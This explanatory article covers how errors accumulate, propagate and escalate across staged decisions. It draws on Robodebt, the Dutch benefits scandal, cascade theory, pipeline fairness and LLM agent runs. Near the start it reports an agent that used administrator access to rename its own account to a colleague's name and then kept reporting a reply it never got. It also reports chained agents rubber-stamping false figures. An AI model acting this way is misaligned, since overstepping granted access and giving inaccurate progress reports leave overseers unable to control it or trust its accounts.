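# How errors compound when AI systems act across a sequence of decisions

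## What does it mean for an error to compound across decision stages?

Many apparently single decisions are made in several stages. At a tax office, for example, a computer program picks out a person's file, an official looks into it, someone works out what the person owes, and another office collects the money from their wages. If the program picked out the file by mistake, every later stage relies partly on that mistake. An error compounds when it becomes more likely, spreads further or does more damage as the sequence goes on. Writers on artificial intelligence also use the word for errors by AI agents, which work through a task in dozens or hundreds of small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

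### Pipelines and runs

A sequence of decisions in which each stage acts on what an earlier stage passed on is usually called a pipeline. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea. Each stage has a decision function, which takes a case and produces an output such as a score or a yes or no, and a rule that uses the output to decide whether the case moves on or stops. Later stages may use some of the earlier outputs as well as the case itself. In hiring, for example, a firm first chooses whom to interview and then picks from the people it interviewed. A parole board sees the prisoner's old risk score and sentence. Mortgage lending forms a loop, because credit scores help determine who gets a loan and past loan decisions help determine credit scores.

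Government enforcement tends to follow a longer pattern. It begins with a flag, an output that marks a person or case for further attention without deciding anything about it. In the investigation, officials gather evidence or ask the person for it. The finding is a conclusion about what happened, for instance that a family received too much benefit. The sanction is the consequence, such as a debt or a fine, and enforcement carries it out through deductions or debt collectors. The appeal comes last and usually happens only if the affected person asks for it, by which time the money may already be gone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), on an Australian programme that raised welfare debts automatically, therefore recommended that the benefits agency not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery.

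An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. It consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores notes and handles retries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" only for the part that picks the next action, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes both model and harness. The wider sense suits a discussion of errors better because a fault can occur in either part. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. The agent makes a plan, calls a tool (such as a web search or a command that edits a file), receives the result as an observation, and uses it to choose its next action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* writes this as an alternating chain of states, actions and observations, in which the state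 covers both the agent's own notes and the outside world.

They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. After 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Sending one message to the wrong person is a small error, but it ruined the run because the agent assumed at every later step that Alex had received the question.

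A run resembles a pipeline in that the output of one stage becomes "the authoritative context for the next", as *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) puts it. An official late in a pipeline and an agent late in a run both work from a short product of earlier work (a score, a label, a line of text), which often carries no record of how doubtful it was. But an agency sets its stages in advance and spreads them over several offices and many months, so different people handle the case. In a run, the same model may choose every step within minutes, and there is no equivalent of an appeal unless somebody builds one in.

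### False positives, base rates and thresholds

A shop has an alarm gate at its door. One day 1,000 customers leave, ten of them with something unpaid in their bags. The gate sounds for nine of those ten, and also for 50 of the 990 who paid, mostly because a cashier forgot to remove a tag. Those 50 are false positives, cases the system flags although nothing is wrong. The one thief the gate misses is a false negative, a case the system doesn't flag although something is wrong.

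The gate errs on only about one honest customer in twenty, which sounds respectable. Yet of the 59 people it stops, 50 are honest, or 85%. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is really present, which here is 1%. Had 100 of the 1,000 customers been stealing, the same gate would have stopped 90 thieves and 45 honest people, and only a third of the alarms would have been false. Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. In 2013 the Dutch National Ombudsman objected that politicians were exaggerating benefit fraud and pointed to the basic pension, where, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), fraud came to 0.0001% of the money paid out. (That is a share of money and not of cases, so it is a rough guide only.)

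A threshold is the level at which a signal counts as a flag. If the shop makes its gate less sensitive, it stops fewer honest customers but lets more thieves through. As long as the two groups' signals overlap, no setting eliminates both errors. Some systems have no fixed threshold and take the highest scores instead. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of staged decisions, that these systems select the same number however strong or weak the pool is. A fraud office that always investigates the thousand most suspicious files will have a thousand suspects even in a year when almost nobody cheated.

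The alarm is only a flag. If the guard asks for a receipt, most of the 50 go home after a minute's embarrassment. If the shop instead bans everyone who sets off the gate, it treats the flag as proof of theft and punishes the 50 false positives for something they didn't do.

### Three processes under one name

People who say that errors compound may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

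Accumulation is the rise in the chance of at least one error as the number of steps grows. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage system for automating reviews of medical research, gives the standard calculation. If each stage is right 95% of the time and the stages fail independently, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The paper adds that this "substantially overstates the problem", since people correct errors along the way and many errors don't cause others.

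Propagation occurs when a later stage treats an earlier output as fact and so passes on its error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) give the example of four AI agents that write a financial report in sequence. A false cost figure of $71.2 billion (the true one was $63.1 billion) becomes a percentage increase, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and finally part of a report that the reviewing agent approves without having the source documents. Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors, and a checking model, GPT-4o, spotted 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. The models were already old by late 2026, so the percentages matter less than the way a checkable number turns into a vague phrase. People also treat earlier outputs as fact. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities wrongly treated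 thousands of parents as fraudsters, debt collectors took a tick in a box marked "1x1" to mean proven fraud. It meant only that the case needed a further look, as Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe explain in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*.

Escalation is the growing harm done by the same error as later stages attach heavier consequences to it. Amnesty International gives an example from the same affair. Parents with a fraud label who had to repay more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, for intent or gross negligence, and with it lost the right to pay in instalments. When the fraud label was wrong, the second label made that mistake much more expensive for the parents.

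A short formula helps to keep accumulation and propagation apart. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) considers a chain of calculations in which approximate stages stand in for exact ones, and bounds the error after stage k as follows:

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ · eₖ₋₁

Here εₖ is the most error that stage k can add itself, eₖ₋₁ is the error it inherits, and Lₖ is the most by which it can multiply the inherited error. Suppose that each of five stages adds one unit of error. If every L is 1, the total is at most 5. If every L is 2, each stage can double the error it inherits, and the limit is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. If every L is one half, the total stays below 2 however many stages there are. The formula applies only to errors that can be measured as a number. A false accusation cannot be measured this way, so for government pipelines the formula is only an aid to thinking. It also has no term for harm.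 The same wrong output may lead to a letter at one stage and the loss of a home at another, so escalation has to be tracked separately.

How much harm compounding errors do depends on reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost the effects of a decision can be undone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2007, updated 2019), a guide for Australian agencies, calls for more scrutiny of decisions that would do serious and irreversible damage than of those with brief, easily reversed effects. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly distinguishes a chatbot's wrong answer, which only misleads, from an agent's deletion of the wrong file, which may do irreversible damage.

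The opposite of compounding is correction by a later stage, the case in which L is below 1. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) measured it in a system that finds items on data dashboards by first picking out the right chart and then locating the item inside it. The first stage was wrong in 38 cases, and the final result was wrong in 24 of those and right in 14. Some of the 14 are weak evidence of correction, because the scoring rule could count a first-stage output as an error even if it contained the item. The system also failed in 150 of the 376 cases in which the first stage was right, so at most 24 of its 174 failures came from a first-stage error. Frequent failure in a long sequence is therefore not by itself evidence of propagation, since a single weak stage can cause it.

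New information can help a system correct earlier errors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) assumes that the influence of an early error in a self-driving car fades exponentially, because new sensor data keep arriving and override it. AI agents also receive new observations but seem to benefit less from them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task.

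### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

The evidence on compounding comes from three different kinds of technology. Automated decisions are older than AI, as the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes, and Robodebt, the best-documented disaster among them, involved no AI. It used arithmetic under fixed rules to average a person's annual income from tax records over the year and look for discrepancies with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. According to Colquhoun (2023), in *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but dropped the idea after its scientific advisers raised doubts about the quality of the data. The European Union's AI Act would probably not count such a program as AI, because its recital 12, as Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) reports, excludes systems that only execute rules written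 by people.

A learned risk model gets its rules from past cases, so errors in those cases can affect later decisions in a way they could not under a fixed rule. According to Amnesty International, the Dutch tax authorities built their model by comparing old benefit applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The model gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The more an application resembled the past incorrect ones, the higher its score, and the officials who reviewed the top scorers received no reason for the score. Enbergs and colleagues report that until 2019 the Dutch tax administration trained and tested risk models on data from its own list of suspected people, so a wrongful suspicion could contribute to another.

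Agents built on language models generate each action afresh instead of following a written formula or a scoring table. Wang and colleagues point out that even a retry may differ in content and form from the original request. An agent can also take steps that nobody foresaw, such as renaming an account to send a message.

Robodebt is relevant to AI agents because most of what turned a bad estimate into a debt lay outside the arithmetic. Colquhoun quotes the Royal Commission's finding that debts based on wrong data went out without any review, and people who received them could not see how the agency had arrived at the amount. These connections between stages would have had the same effect on a wrong score from a learned model or a wrong line in an agent's notes. Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, objected to drawing lessons about AI from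 Robodebt, since it was "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He is right about the technology, but the lesson here is about how the stages connect. The rule's simplicity also makes the case easier to study, because an investigator can separate what the calculation got wrong from what the later stages did with it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that this simplicity made the harms entirely predictable from the outset.

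Robodebt does not, however, show how often a learned model or an agent errs. Nor does it show how likely a slip is somewhere in a hundred varied steps, because its central fault was a single flawed method applied to a great many people, which is repetition rather than accumulation. Its rules also stayed the same until a person changed them, whereas an agent that reads an error message at step 40 can, at least in principle, go back and repair step 12.

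## When do later stages remove an early error, and when do they preserve it?

A later stage can remove an early error only if it uses evidence that doesn't depend on the earlier output. For example, when a risk score wrongly flags a claimant, an investigator who calls the employer may learn that the claimant reported the right wages all along, but one who only reads the score before signing the form has no way to discover the error.

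### An example with 100,000 claimants

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them, or 2,000, are committing fraud. A program flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the 98,000 honest claimants. That makes 1,600 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged people are fraudsters.

An investigator then examines every flagged person from scratch and reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, for honest people and fraudsters alike. The investigator confirms 1,440 of the 1,600 fraudsters and wrongly clears 160. Of the 4,900 honest people, the investigator clears 4,410 and wrongly concludes that 490 committed fraud. The agency sanctions 1,930 people in all, about 75% of whom committed fraud.

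Now suppose the investigator is busy and copies the flag in a random half of the cases, but examines the other half as carefully as before. Of the honest people, 2,450 receive a sanction without anyone looking at their file. The investigator examines the other 2,450 and gets 10% of them wrong, which adds 245 for a total of 2,695. The same sum for the fraudsters gives 800 + 720 = 1,520. Only 36% of the sanctions are now correct.

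| | Honest people | Fraudsters | Share who are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Flagged | 4,900 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Sanctioned, independent investigator | 490 | 1,440 | 75% |
| Sanctioned, investigator copies half the flags | 2,695 | 1,520 | 36% |

An investigator who copies flags catches 80 fraudsters whom the careful investigator would have cleared by mistake, but also sanctions 2,205 more honest people, about 28 for each extra fraudster. Even copying one flag in ten nearly doubles the number of honest people sanctioned, from 490 to 931.

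The share of false flags that survives is c + (1 − c) × e, where c is the share of flags the investigator copies and e is the investigator's own error rate. An investigator who copies half the flags and makes no errors on the rest would still leave 2,450 honest people sanctioned, so better training cannot remove the errors that copying preserves. An investigator who sees only flagged cases also cannot find the 400 fraudsters the program missed.

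A second investigator who was just as good and started afresh would cut the 490 wrongful sanctions to 49. In practice, both investigators may rely on the same file. Suppose 400 of the 490 mistakes came from an incorrect wage record. The second investigator reads the same record, repeats all 400 mistakes and corrects only 81 of the other 90, which leaves 409. Statisticians call such errors correlated because two checkers tend to make them on the same cases, even when neither copies the other. The second check therefore adds little.

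The example probably overstates the independent investigator's accuracy. The program flagged those 4,900 honest people because something in their records looked odd, and the same oddity may mislead a person. Someone who is right about 90% of ordinary files may do worse on flagged ones. The copying rate of one half is also invented, and only experiments can show how often real reviewers follow a machine.

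### Information cascades

Economists showed in two separate papers in 1992 that people can end up copying others even when they are careful and perfectly rational, not only when they are lazy or overworked.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's hint, which cancels their own hint for B. That leaves only the 51%, so they go to A too. The second person would have gone to A with either hint, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people eat at A, although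 their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the informational cascade, which occurs when a person does best to follow the people ahead regardless of his or her own information. In their basic model, people choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

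Suppose three officials, Ann, Bob and Carol, decide in turn whether a claimant committed fraud. Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her decision. If his own agrees with it, he decides as she did. If it conflicts, they cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both decide it was fraud, Carol reasons that Ann certainly had evidence of fraud and Bob probably did. Evidence of innocence from her would not outweigh theirs, so she decides it was fraud whatever she has found. The fourth official therefore learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after that. If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol follows her own, as Ann did.

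With signals that are right 70% of the time, Ann and Bob are both right with probability 59.5%, both wrong with probability 19.5%, and split with probability 21%. Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that the queue ends in a wrong cascade is 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%. The general formula for a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

and at 90% accuracy it leaves a 6% chance of a wrong one. These are poor returns on so many people. One official with 70% accuracy is wrong 30% of the time, so an endless queue of colleagues improves on that by only five points. Three officials who decided without seeing each other's choices and then took a majority vote would do better, with an error rate of 22%.

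A more accurate first decision can make later ones less accurate. If Ann is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Bob no longer tosses a coin when they disagree. He always follows Ann because her evidence is slightly better than his, and so does everyone after him. The whole queue is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if Ann were no more accurate than the others. A program that is slightly more accurate than the officials who check it could have the same effect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, notes that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, took the precaution of having junior judges vote before senior ones.

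These cascades depend on people seeing decisions without the evidence behind them. If Carol could read Bob's notes, she would know whether he had found anything or had tossed a coin. When everyone can see all the earlier evidence, it keeps accumulating, and later deciders eventually get the answer right. A file with the payslips in it can therefore lead to better decisions than a file with only the word "fraud", even with the same officials. Following others does no harm in itself. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found that, in an experiment where all the evidence was public, people benefited from also seeing what others had chosen.

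The theory has several other conditions that real offices may not meet:

- Nobody's evidence may be strong enough to outweigh a few predecessors. If an official occasionally finds near-conclusive proof, such as written confirmation from an employer, wrong cascades eventually break.
- The choice must be coarse. An official who records a probability instead of a yes or no reveals something about the evidence each time. A few extra options can backfire, though. In one version of the model in the 2021 survey, where large mistakes cost disproportionately more than small ones, adding a middle option leads the first person to choose it whatever the evidence, and everyone else follows.
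- Nobody may suffer for disagreeing. Cascades in the model are fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on, and one new public fact can overturn them. An official who fears blame for clearing a flagged person has another reason to conform, and a new fact won't remove it.

The even starting odds also matter. In the claimant example, a flag is 16 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest person (80% against 5%), while a finding of innocence is nine times as likely for an honest person as for a fraudster (90% against 10%). An investigator who believed that half of all claimants cheat would still put the odds at 16 to 9 in favour of fraud after finding nothing wrong, so they would see no point in investigating. At the true base rate of 2%, the same finding leaves the odds at about 28 to 1 in favour of innocence. Copying the flag is therefore rational here only for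 someone who greatly overestimates how common fraud is.

### Cascades among language models

Language models that see one another's choices also herd, and most of them do so more than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, agents could also see how many recommendations each song had already received. Seeing these counts changed what agents running the same model recommended. On average, the change was about nine times as large as in an older experiment with human listeners when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents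 predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who judged without the counts did. The comparison with people is rough, since they listened to real songs and downloaded them. There is also no correct choice of song, so the experiment measured influence rather than error.

Credit decisions are closer to a government pipeline. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) passed 5,760 invented loan applications along chains of four agents, the last of which made the decision. Agents built on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected roughly 20% of errors. With large models, agreement rose above 99.9% and correction fell below 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes cascades worse, but Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general index of capability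 herded less.

The song experiment is better evidence on this point because it covered more and newer models and compared each with its own independent choices. In the credit chains, all four agents ran on the same model, so they might have agreed just as often without seeing each other's answers. That would mean their errors were correlated rather than cascading. Order did have some effect, since the large models' approval rates varied by at least 14 percentage points depending on which agent went first. The distinction matters less for a pipeline than for the theory, because the three later agents corrected almost nothing in either case.

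### Fair stages can make an unfair pipeline

An agency might hope to control all this by testing each stage separately. Research on fairness shows why that can fail.

Bower and colleagues study a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people from two groups have the same chance of selection. They prove that, under certain conditions, advantages and disadvantages multiply from stage to stage. If qualified minority applicants have 1.1 times the majority's chance of an interview and then 1.2 times its chance of a job offer, they have 1.32 times its chance overall. If they have 0.9 times the majority's chance at each of the two stages, they have 0.81 times its chance overall.

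The main condition is that the interview stage must treat people fairly according to their ability to do the job, which the last stage measures. In practice, it may judge them by the quality of their CVs instead. Suppose two groups each have 100 able applicants. In one group 80 have a good CV, and in the other only 40 do, because nobody showed the rest how to write one. The firm interviews everyone with a good CV and hires half of the able people it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet one group gets 40 jobs and the other 20. The hiring stage may be unable to correct this because it can choose only among the people who were interviewed.

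In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) use the standard that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. They prove that two stages can each meet this standard while the pipeline as a whole violates it to any degree. Their proof divides everyone into arbitrary groups. The first stage picks one group at random, so everyone has an equal chance of being picked. The second stage gives everyone in that group the top score if it is, say, group 7, and zero otherwise, so it treats everyone it scores alike. But if two identical people are in groups 7 and 8, the first gets the top score when picked and the second gets zero.

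In one of the realistic examples that Dwork and colleagues also give, Dan and Ivan are equally weak employees at a company that puts the worst performers in each team on probation. Dan's teammates are mostly strong, while Ivan has one weaker teammate and another who is barely better than him. Even under a version of the rule that treats similar teammates similarly, Dan's chance of probation is 60% and Ivan's is 33%. An auditor who separately checks how the company forms teams and how it ranks people within each team will find nothing wrong, because neither check compares Dan with Ivan. A fraud office that sanctioned the most suspicious tenth of each investigator's caseload would create the same problem. Testing the whole pipeline would expose most such cases, but the office would have to repeat the test whenever it changed any stage.

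Fair stages can still combine into a fair process. The problem Dwork and colleagues describe disappears if the second stage judges each person on their own merits, regardless of who else is in the group. They also show that if the second stage compares people, the first can still protect them by giving similar people similar chances of landing in each kind of group. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) prove that equal treatment of groups at every stage guarantees equal treatment overall, provided that every stage uses the same definition of a good candidate. But requiring fairness at every stage can lower precision, the share of selected people who are good candidates. In their tests on three standard datasets, a process that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as one that had to be fair at every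 stage.

### When findings retrain the flag

Many systems learn from the cases they pick out, so a mistake made late in the pipeline can affect which cases the first stage picks next. In the claimant example with copying, 2,695 of the 4,215 people on record as fraudsters are honest. A program trained on those records would learn to look for more people like them, much as the Dutch tax administration's risk models learned from its own list of suspects.

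Even correct findings can mislead, because an agency finds wrongdoing only where it looks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem with a model of software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each area to get patrols in proportion to its crime.

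If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols. The urn's long-run mix is instead random and depends on the balls it started with. Ensign and colleagues start with 609 and 379 recorded incidents from two areas of Oakland, California. With those figures and equal crime rates, the first area would receive about 62% of the patrols indefinitely. Its extra visits produce extra records, which keep its share of visits the same, so the early imbalance neither grows nor fades.

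When the crime rates differ, the imbalance grows. If a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, in the long run every patrol goes to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. This happens very slowly. On average, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's, so if the two counts start equal, B's must grow by a factor of about 30 billion before A's share falls to a tenth. Runaway feedback becomes a practical danger when the rates are further apart or the system stops using old records. A simulation of the two Oakland areas had both features, and over 1,000 days the patrols ended up going entirely to the busier area, whose fair share was 56.7%.

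Residents report some crimes to the police themselves, regardless of where the patrols are. Like an independent investigator, these reports add evidence that the earlier decision did not select, so they reduce the feedback loop's error but do not remove it. If crime rates are 10% in area A and 20% in area B, and reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 27% of the patrols in the end. It should have 33%, and without the reports it would end up with none.

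One proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police patrol each area. If patrols visit area A on 90% of days and area B on the other 10%, the system keeps only 10% of the crimes they discover in A but 90% of those they discover in B. In simulations, each area's share of patrols then settled near its true share of crime.

The analysis and the correction both generously assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate, that residents report it at its true rate, and that the system uses only counts. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their correction might therefore fail. The correction would also do little about false findings of benefit fraud, because discarding records compensates for how often investigators look but doesn't fix a record that wrongly labels an honest person a fraudster.

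When a benefit agency misses a fraud, it rarely gets a report like a resident's call to the police. It can check some unflagged people at random instead, but this takes a lot of work. In the claimant example, 400 fraudsters remain among 93,500 unflagged people, so a thousand random checks would find about four.

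## What happened at each stage of Robodebt?

Before 2015, a mismatch between a person's tax record and what they had told Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, was a reason for officials to investigate. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), put the number at about 300,000 a year. Staff ranked the mismatches by risk and looked into roughly 20,000. They could use legal powers to ask an employer what it had paid and when, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the match.

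Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, did away with most of this. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to pursue every mismatch since 2010–11 and planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 alone, 39 times the old number. To make this affordable, it stopped asking employers and left recipients to explain the mismatch. If someone didn't reply or left gaps, the department filled in the missing fortnights with an average from the tax data. Officials had previously investigated a person's earnings before claiming money back, but now the person had to show what they had earned, sometimes six years later. O'Brien and Chen (2024), in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, point out that Centrelink had earlier told people to keep such records for only six months.

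### The averaging error

These benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for the year or for the period of a job. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

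| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income reported to Centrelink | none required | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | none | A$1,000 |

The person reported their income correctly for every fortnight on the benefit, yet appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the department will claim back A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total.

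Checking the annual total doesn't reveal the error, because the total is right. Mr S, a casual security guard who complained to the Ombudsman, accepted the tax figure online because it matched what he had earned that year. The department averaged it and told him he owed A$3,777.43. After he updated his income details and asked for a reassessment, the debt fell to zero.

The department averaged income over the dates of employment in the tax record, which did not always span the whole year, so an employer who entered the right end date would have prevented the error in the example. Correct dates did not help people like Mr S, whose hours varied within a job.

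Averaging could also work in a recipient's favour. Suppose the first A$100 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit. Someone who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose a little benefit in the first, but because their average is A$100, they appear to owe nothing. When the Ombudsman's office asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department replied that it had done no modelling.

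It did have an analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amount officials worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but O'Brien and Chen report that most of the errors overstated the debt.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their pay was steady. Without such evidence, averaging was a guess, and a poor one for many people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

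### One debt, from the match to the debt collector

Ms H, another person in Glenn's report, had a work history much like the one in the example. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits, and she says she told Centrelink at the time that the job had ended. The tax data showed her in that job for the whole financial year, until June 2011. An officer who compared the tax data with her original claim might have noticed the conflict, but the department no longer reviewed mismatches by hand before writing to people.

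Centrelink sent her a letter on 30 September 2016. At that time its letters left out the helpline number for these reviews and asked people to "confirm" their income, without clearly explaining that doing so could increase a debt. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people seldom opened. The department had reason to expect that many people would not reply, since about 60% of people in its 2015 pilot had not responded. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped them from sending it.

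Ms H didn't reply, so the department applied the averaged figure and sent her a notice for A$5,874.53. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee when someone didn't reply. The law exempted anyone with a reasonable excuse for not providing information, but the first letters in July 2016 didn't mention the exemption, and a person who had never received a letter had little chance to claim it. The department stopped charging the fee automatically in these cases after the Ombudsman's office objected.

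Replying online did not always help. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out where to enter her fortnightly earnings, so the department averaged her earnings and billed her A$2,203.24. She asked for a reassessment and says she learned by text message at 2 a.m. the next day that the original decision stood. A specialist later went through her payslips and reduced the debt to A$332.21.

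In November Ms H uploaded bank statements and her employment contract and asked for a reassessment. This was the best chance to remove the error, because an officer now had evidence that didn't come from the tax office. But the officer decided that she had worked for the whole year, which the department later accepted was a mistake. The department then mistakenly wrote to her that she didn't need to do anything further. Eight days later, a debt collector demanded immediate payment of the full amount.

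Ms H called Centrelink, and staff sent her back to the website. She called again and asked whether Centrelink could contact her former employer, which had changed owners several times. She says an officer told her that contacting the employer was her responsibility and that without payslips and a separation certificate there was nothing she could do. The department had the legal power to ask the employer but had chosen not to use it. The department eventually reduced her debt to zero.

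Debt collectors were badly placed to correct errors. The department referred debts to them automatically when people made no arrangement to pay, as it did with Ms G, who had emailed 18 days earlier to ask for an explanation. It paid the collectors a commission on what they recovered. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on a class action by recipients, Murphy (2021) explains that if a person still didn't pay, the government could take the money from their tax refund or bank account. Someone could therefore lose money without ever having answered a letter.

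Glenn gives the original and corrected amounts for five people, including these four. Their combined debt fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210. All five had complained, so they are not representative of everyone with a debt.

The department's own statistics are no better as a measure of accuracy. The department said about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Glenn rightly objected that asking someone about a mismatch is not an error. But the 80% included debts that existed only because the recipient had not replied, so the figure did not show that those debts were correct.

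### How many people, and how much money

Murphy's judgment gives the clearest count of the people affected. The figures in circulation differ mainly because they cover different groups:

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| 381,000 | People who had a debt based wholly or partly on averaging and from whom the government collected money |
| 433,000 | The 381,000, plus about 52,000 who had such a debt but from whom it collected nothing |
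| 648,000 | Everyone in the class action: the 433,000, about 13,000 who had paid too much before officials recalculated an averaged debt, and about 202,000 whose final debts rested on payslips, bank statements or similar evidence |

Another common figure is 526,000. The government referred to "more than 500,000 victims" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, without saying whom it was counting. Any total above 433,000 must include people whose debt was never based on averaging, or no longer was. Ms D may belong in such a total, because her final debt was calculated from her payslips. There is a good case for counting her, since she had to fight a bill more than six times too high.

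The government raised about A$1.76 billion in averaged debts, or roughly A$4,070 per person, and collected about A$751 million of it. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives figures of A$1.73 billion and almost A$752 million, which appear to be slightly different estimates of the same amounts. The government later promised to refund what it had collected, and in June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

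The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department reports that the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being subjected to the scheme, and it was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

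### What officials knew about the law

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. In 2014 its lawyers advised that debts based on averaged income might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief that said the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the next month didn't mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

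According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that one senior official at Human Services had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the head of that department knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had disappeared. But it found no evidence that the two officials who first developed the idea knew at the time that it was unlawful.

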